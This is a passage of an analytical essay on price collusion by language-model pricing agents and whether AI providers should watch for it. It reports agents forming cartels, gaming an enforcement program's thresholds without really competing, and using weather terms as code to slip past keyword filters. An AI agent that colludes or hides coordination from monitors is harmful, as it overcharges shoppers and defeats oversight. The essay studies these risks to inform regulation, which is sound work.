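The written ban had no reliable effect. With it, the average collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Outside enforcement lowered the average in all six combinations of models, but it required frequent intervention, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Each fine was 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, depending on the firm's record.

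These results are strong evidence against relying on a sentence in the prompt, but weaker evidence that the enforcement restored competition. The program punished firms for specialising and dominating a product, and the collusion score was based on the same measures. Agents could therefore improve their score by making some of both products while keeping total output low. The firms' combined profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines could account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the program's thresholds without really competing.

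Their reasoning about penalties is useful for a provider anyway. For a penalty to deter a firm that cares only about profit, it is enough that:

chance of detection × size of penalty ≥ gain from collusion

At $1.80 a bulb, each light-bulb shop earns about $98 more per 1,000 shoppers than it would under competition. If the enforcer catches one case in five, the penalty must be at least $490 per 1,000 shoppers to offset that gain. The program in the experiment could see both firms' output and take money from them directly. A model provider may see only some of the competitors and usually has no power to fine them.

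A provider's main threat is to withdraw the service. This is a serious threat to a supermarket chain that has built its purchasing system around the model, but a weak one to a small shop that can switch providers in an afternoon. A marketplace where all the sellers trade would often be a better enforcer, because it can see every seller's prices and charge penalties through its fees.

A provider's usage rules work much like the written ban. They won't stop an agent that doesn't consider them, but they give the provider a reason to act when it learns of a breach. They would be more useful against the pricing vendor, whose staff can read a rule against pooling competitors' data and redesign the product. The provider would still have to check that the vendor had complied.

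### Separating data and suspending accounts

Providers already have one safeguard against passing secrets between competitors. Anthropic promises not to train on retained customer data without the customer's express permission, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Unless customers agree, the model cannot learn from shops' profits that higher prices earn more, which is how prices rose in Cao and Hu's analysis. An application vendor can still combine competing hotels' data before sending a request to the model.

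A provider that looks for collusion could undermine this separation. If it copied four shops' prices, costs and instructions into one database, its investigators would know as much as Bob, the petrol stations' consultant. They would need to keep that information away from anyone who advises the shops. Storage that each customer controls reduces this risk but makes the shops' records harder to compare.

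A provider that finds a cartel may not have to close the customers' accounts. Before releasing a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic added an option to disable that tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A provider could similarly refuse requests that let the supermarkets' agents contact rival buyers. The agents could still compare offers and order milk, so the supermarkets could keep it in stock while the provider investigated.

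This narrower response depends on how each chain got the model. If one of them used Amazon Bedrock, the provider might need Amazon's help to find the right account. If another had downloaded the weights, the provider could neither read the agent's messages nor switch it off. The provider could train the next version to refuse such deals, but the chain could keep using the version it had.

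## Whether providers should have a duty to look

Providers currently decide for themselves whether to watch for collusion among their customers. The argument for requiring them to do so has three premises:

1. A provider can see conduct that spans several firms.
2. It can prevent the harm more cheaply than the victims or the deployers can.
3. It will do too little unless the law makes it liable.

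The reasoning comes from accident law. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If a manufacturer can fit a $100 guard to a machine and prevent $1,000 of injuries, while workers would need $500 of protective clothing, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard. The light-bulb shoppers resemble the workers, because someone who buys ten bulbs a year at $1.80 loses $4.70, too little to justify hiring an economist.

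### How much one provider can see

How much of a market a provider can see depends on which records it keeps and on whether rivals chose the same provider. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of the market for business customers, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. If rivals picked providers at random in those proportions, two rivals would pick the same one about 28 percent of the time, and four would all pick the same one about 3 percent of the time. Firms do not choose at random, and a popular application could bring a whole industry to one provider, but providers probably seldom see a whole market.

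Suppose two light-bulb shops use Claude and two use Gemini. Anthropic and Google would each see all four public prices, because every agent reads them, but each would see the costs and instructions of only two shops. A duty to look might make this worse, because firms that wanted to collude could spread themselves across providers or download a model's weights.

The operator of a marketplace can see every seller, regardless of which model the seller's agent uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that a marketplace ban collusion in its terms and require firms to share what they learn from monitoring their own agents. A firm that found signs of collusion would have to tell the marketplace and withdraw its agent. If that failed, the marketplace would look for matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents involved. This could also suspend the agents of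 honest sellers who all raised their prices because copper became more expensive. The proposal would not help the light-bulb shoppers, because the four shops sell through their own websites.

### Who can act most cheaply

The provider has its clearest advantage in training, because one change to a model reaches every customer. Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the properties that make a pricing algorithm collusive are separate from those that make it useful, so developers can remove them without making it much less useful. That is plausible for a model's tendency to propose cartels, but less so for the light-bulb agents, which need to respond to their rivals' prices.

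Deployers are often better placed to monitor. Any of the three supermarket chains could discover the milk deal by reading only its own agent's messages. In the pooled-data case, the vendor could stop combining the hotels' figures. But these firms may profit from the conduct they would be looking for, so the party that can most easily prevent the harm does not always have the best reason to act. For that reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends making firms' controls on their own agents compulsory. A duty on the provider could be a second-best answer where the deployer cannot be trusted.

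### What a provider would do anyway

Some improvement has come without a law clearly requiring it. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected cartels of the kind its predecessor had joined. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) suggests that some sellers may want algorithms that provably do not collude, and that platforms such as eBay may want to recommend only algorithms that will not implicate them in price fixing.

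But that demand comes from fear of liability, which the light-bulb shops have little reason to feel. Each earns $98 more per 1,000 shoppers at $1.80 than it would under competition, so none would pay extra for a model that competed harder. The provider collects the same usage fees either way, so it has no financial reason to spend much on finding the overcharge.

Economists are less sure about application vendors. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, analyse a vendor that charges competing firms a fixed fee and has no agreement with them to raise prices. They conclude that the vendor earns the most by leaving the average price at the competitive level but making prices vary more with demand. If hotels that each had equally good software would charge $200 on a busy night and $100 on a quiet one, the vendor might recommend $220 and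 $80. It would threaten to withdraw its service to keep hotels from departing from those rates.

This result weakens the case for assuming that a shared vendor inflates prices, but it depends on a market of very many small firms, unlike a resort with six hotels. Harrington also discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained him, although nobody connected with that litigation funded the study. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), Harrington accepts that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend inflated prices even without its clients' knowledge. According to Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, algorithms that respond to rivals' private demand make competitors' prices move more closely together, especially when one vendor designs them all.

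### When looking creates liability

Suppose one provider searches its records each month and finds 50 groups of accounts that might be colluding, but has the staff to investigate only ten. If the milk deal is among the other 40, the dairy's lawyers may later obtain a document showing that the provider had a warning and did nothing. A second provider that never searches has no such document, so under the current law on notice, the first provider could face a greater risk of liability even though it tried harder.

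American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider with no particular suspicion about the supermarkets would not meet that test by declining to search.

Internet companies once faced the same problem, because moderating content could expose them to more liability than leaving it alone. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried but did not review. Four years later, a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which among other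 things protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), online intermediaries similarly do not lose their legal protection merely because they investigate illegal content.

Neither law is likely to protect a model provider accused of assisting a cartel, since its own model wrote the agents' messages. A new statute could use the same idea. It could, for example, require a court to disregard what a provider's search had found, but only if the provider reported the suspected cartel to the authorities within 30 days and took reasonable steps to stop it.

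A provider might do only the minimum needed to qualify. It could run a cheap keyword filter, which would miss agents that use weather terms as code for prices, and then claim to have looked. A duty to look has a similar weakness. Providers would no longer benefit from not looking, but they could still benefit from a poor search, so the rule would have to specify how good the search must be.

### When the monitor resembles a hub

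An investigator checking whether the light-bulb shops are colluding would want all four shops' costs, sales and instructions. Courts worry when one company holds that kind of information about competitors. Chen (2026) explains in a New York University law review article that the court in the RealPage renters' case gave most weight to the fact that each landlord supplied confidential data knowing that its competitors did the same. If every provider's contract said that the provider searches for collusion, each shop would also know that its rivals' data was going to the same place.

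The important difference is that an investigator would not use the data to recommend anything to customers, as RealPage allegedly did with rents. In *Mach v. Yardi* (2025), a California case Chen describes, the rent-software vendor Yardi won before trial because renters could not show from its source code that it had shared confidential information between landlords. A provider that could prove where its customers' data went would have a similar defence.

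The practical risk is that customers' information could leak within the provider, for example if an engineer who has studied four shops' costs moves to a team that trains the model to set prices. The provider could bar investigators from sales, training and product work, and let them pass on only a decision to warn or suspend an account. That would work only as long as managers respected the barrier, and customers could not check whether they did.

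Reporting only aggregated results would reveal less. A provider might tell an authority that prices in one group of household-goods shops seem unusually high, without giving any shop's costs. The authority would know which group to investigate, but the provider could not use the report to decide whose account to suspend.

An outside auditor would be more credible and could examine several providers' records together. The three-year compliance monitor in the RealPage settlement is a partial precedent. Truth on the Market's *The Government Enters the Data-Sharing Game* (2025) describes the settlement's aim as software that works as a calculator for each landlord instead of a coordinator for the industry. But that monitor checks one company against a specific list of promises. An auditor searching for unknown cartels among a provider's customers would have a far larger and vaguer job, and would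 hold rivals' secrets.

### Policing customers who are also competitors

A duty to look would also give providers a reason to examine, and sometimes cut off, companies they compete with. Suppose a provider plans to launch its own hotel-pricing product. Investigating the vendor that serves the six hotels would show the provider how the vendor's product works and who buys it. Suspending the vendor for suspected collusion would then remove a competitor before the provider's launch.

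Providers have cut off competitors before. According to Brookings, Anthropic withdrew Claude from the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Later that year Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product without its approval. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to develop competing models.

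These disputes show that providers can act quickly against a named customer when they want to. They also show why a vendor might distrust a provider's finding that the vendor had broken competition law. However, none of the disputes was about price-fixing, and a company may have good reasons not to supply a direct rival.

A report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and Brookings supports it. Under such a rule, a provider that suspended the hotel vendor would also have to suspend its own pricing product if that product pooled hotels' data. In March 2026 Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a rule, and existing American law seldom forces a company to deal with a competitor. A narrower safeguard would let an outside body review any suspension for collusion when the provider sells a rival product.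 Suspended vendors can also switch models, which limits the damage unless all the leading providers refuse to serve them.

### Warnings between providers

If some of the four light-bulb shops use Claude and others use Gemini, Anthropic and Google could each see more by comparing records. But the two companies also compete with each other, so sharing data on customers, usage and fees could make it easier for them to coordinate their own prices. An agreement to suspend the same shops could look like a boycott, which can also violate Section 1.

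The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because the information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. That reasoning would apply well to a warning that a model proposes cartels when it can email other agents, but not to a list of four shops with their costs and prices.

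The providers could reduce the risk by sending separate reports to a competition authority. Anthropic would report on its two shops and Google on the other two, and neither would see the other's report or promise to suspend anyone. This is slower than a direct warning, and the authority would need enough staff to read the reports.

### Six possible rules

American legislators have mostly regulated what data pricing software may use instead of requiring anyone to look for collusion. One federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would presume an unlawful agreement from the use or distribution of certain algorithms that draw on competitors' private data. Chen calls such measures blunt and warns that this one could threaten Uber, whose drivers share their location with an app that sets their fares. The main alternatives for providers and vendors are:

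| Rule | Who bears the cost | What it misses | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Shoppers and suppliers | Harm that only a provider could notice | The *Cox* majority's reasoning comes closest |
| Duty to act on notice | Complainants first, then the provider | Harm that victims cannot detect | DLA Piper's signs of awareness point this way |
| Testing before release | The provider | Effects of customers' instructions and later rivals | Sethi supports similar tests, but for investigating algorithms already in use |
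| Liability for a measured tendency | The provider, and customers through higher fees | Harm that appears only alongside other models | Sethi, for pricing algorithms |
| Harrington and Weinstein's remedy | Probably the vendor | General models that nobody designed for pricing | Harrington and Weinstein |
| Counting independent decision-makers | Providers and the authority | Whether anyone did anything wrong | Xu and colleagues |

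The best argument against a duty to look is that the evidence of harm is thin. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, calls banning rivals from using the same pricing vendor "extreme and unjustified by the existing evidence". Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find reliance on one algorithm in fields such as hiring and lending less problematic than critics suppose. But these are arguments against banning shared algorithms, and a duty to look would let rivals keep sharing one.

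Under a rule that requires providers to act on notice, a provider has little to do until someone complains. The rule suits the milk deal because the dairy has the messages to support a complaint. It would do little for the light-bulb shoppers, who could complain only of lawful tacit collusion. Legislators would have to decide whether a provider must stop its customers from doing something lawful.

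**Testing before release.** The result depends heavily on which behavior is tested. One method, which Sethi recommends to investigators, is to force one algorithm to cut its price and check whether the other punishes it with a period of low prices. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that simple learning programs can get stuck at high prices in a way that such tests can miss. Lee's Claude agents might also pass, because they responded to only 18 percent of undercuts after the opening rounds.

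Another method measures regret, the extra profit an agent could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes it as an audit of the data that algorithms collect in use, but a provider could also apply it to simulated markets before release. Under the demand formula in Lee's experiment, a light-bulb shop earns about $180 per 1,000 shoppers when all four shops charge $1.80. If it had charged $1.50 while the others kept their prices at $1.80, it would have earned about $245. An agent that keeps passing up that $65 would fail the test, whether or not it punishes anyone. An agent that is merely bad at pricing, like the GPT agents that drifted to $3.00, would also fail, but shoppers overpay in either case.

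A regret test can also miss coordination. Xu and colleagues found that bidders whose bids matched showed no more regret than honest bidders whose bids varied for unexplained reasons. The two antique dealers could therefore pass the test while the seller of the clock lost money.

Sethi would go beyond testing and let courts treat the use of a collusive algorithm as evidence of an unlawful agreement. A court could then order changes to how the algorithm learns, such as removing rivals' past prices from its memory or penalising collusion during training. Keppo and colleagues found some support for the first change, since their agents charged less when only one could see its rival's past prices. Removing past prices might not be enough for Claude, since every Claude agent in Lee's markets opened at $2.50, before it had any price history.

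Early evidence also supports penalties. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a simulated regulator that deducts expected damages from a firm's profit, taking more the higher the firm's prices are and the longer they stay high. The deductions restrained language-model agents under the settings tested, although other settings could work better or worse. The simulation also gave the regulator the competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

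A harder problem for this rule is that a general model has no single tendency to measure, since the results in Lee's markets depended on which models competed. A provider could be liable one month and not the next if its customers' rivals switched models.

*A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, a December 2025 working paper by Harrington and Samuel Weinstein, addresses vendors that cause harm on their own, which hub-and-spoke conspiracy law does not cover. Harrington had already criticised other recent proposals for neglecting the benefits of better pricing and perhaps failing to prevent the harm. A remedy aimed at pricing vendors fits the pooled-data case better than the light-bulb case, where the provider never designed a pricing product.

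**Counting decision-makers.** Authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Four equal light-bulb shops score 0.25, and a monopoly scores 1. In the Ethereum auctions, Xu and colleagues raised the index from 0.07 to 0.23 just by grouping names that belonged to the same company. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated, so the auctions met that definition only after the names were grouped.

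Xu and colleagues could identify most of the known groups from public bids alone because names with the same owner bid so similarly. Shared models would be much harder to find that way because the link between agents on the same model was so weak. To find them, an authority would need providers to disclose which competitors they serve, and application vendors to disclose the same for customers the provider cannot identify.

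The concentration index depends on how shops that use the same model are counted. Treating four equal-sized shops as a single decision-maker would raise the index from 0.25 to 1, the score of a monopoly, even though the shops might still compete. A high score should therefore lead to an investigation rather than a penalty.
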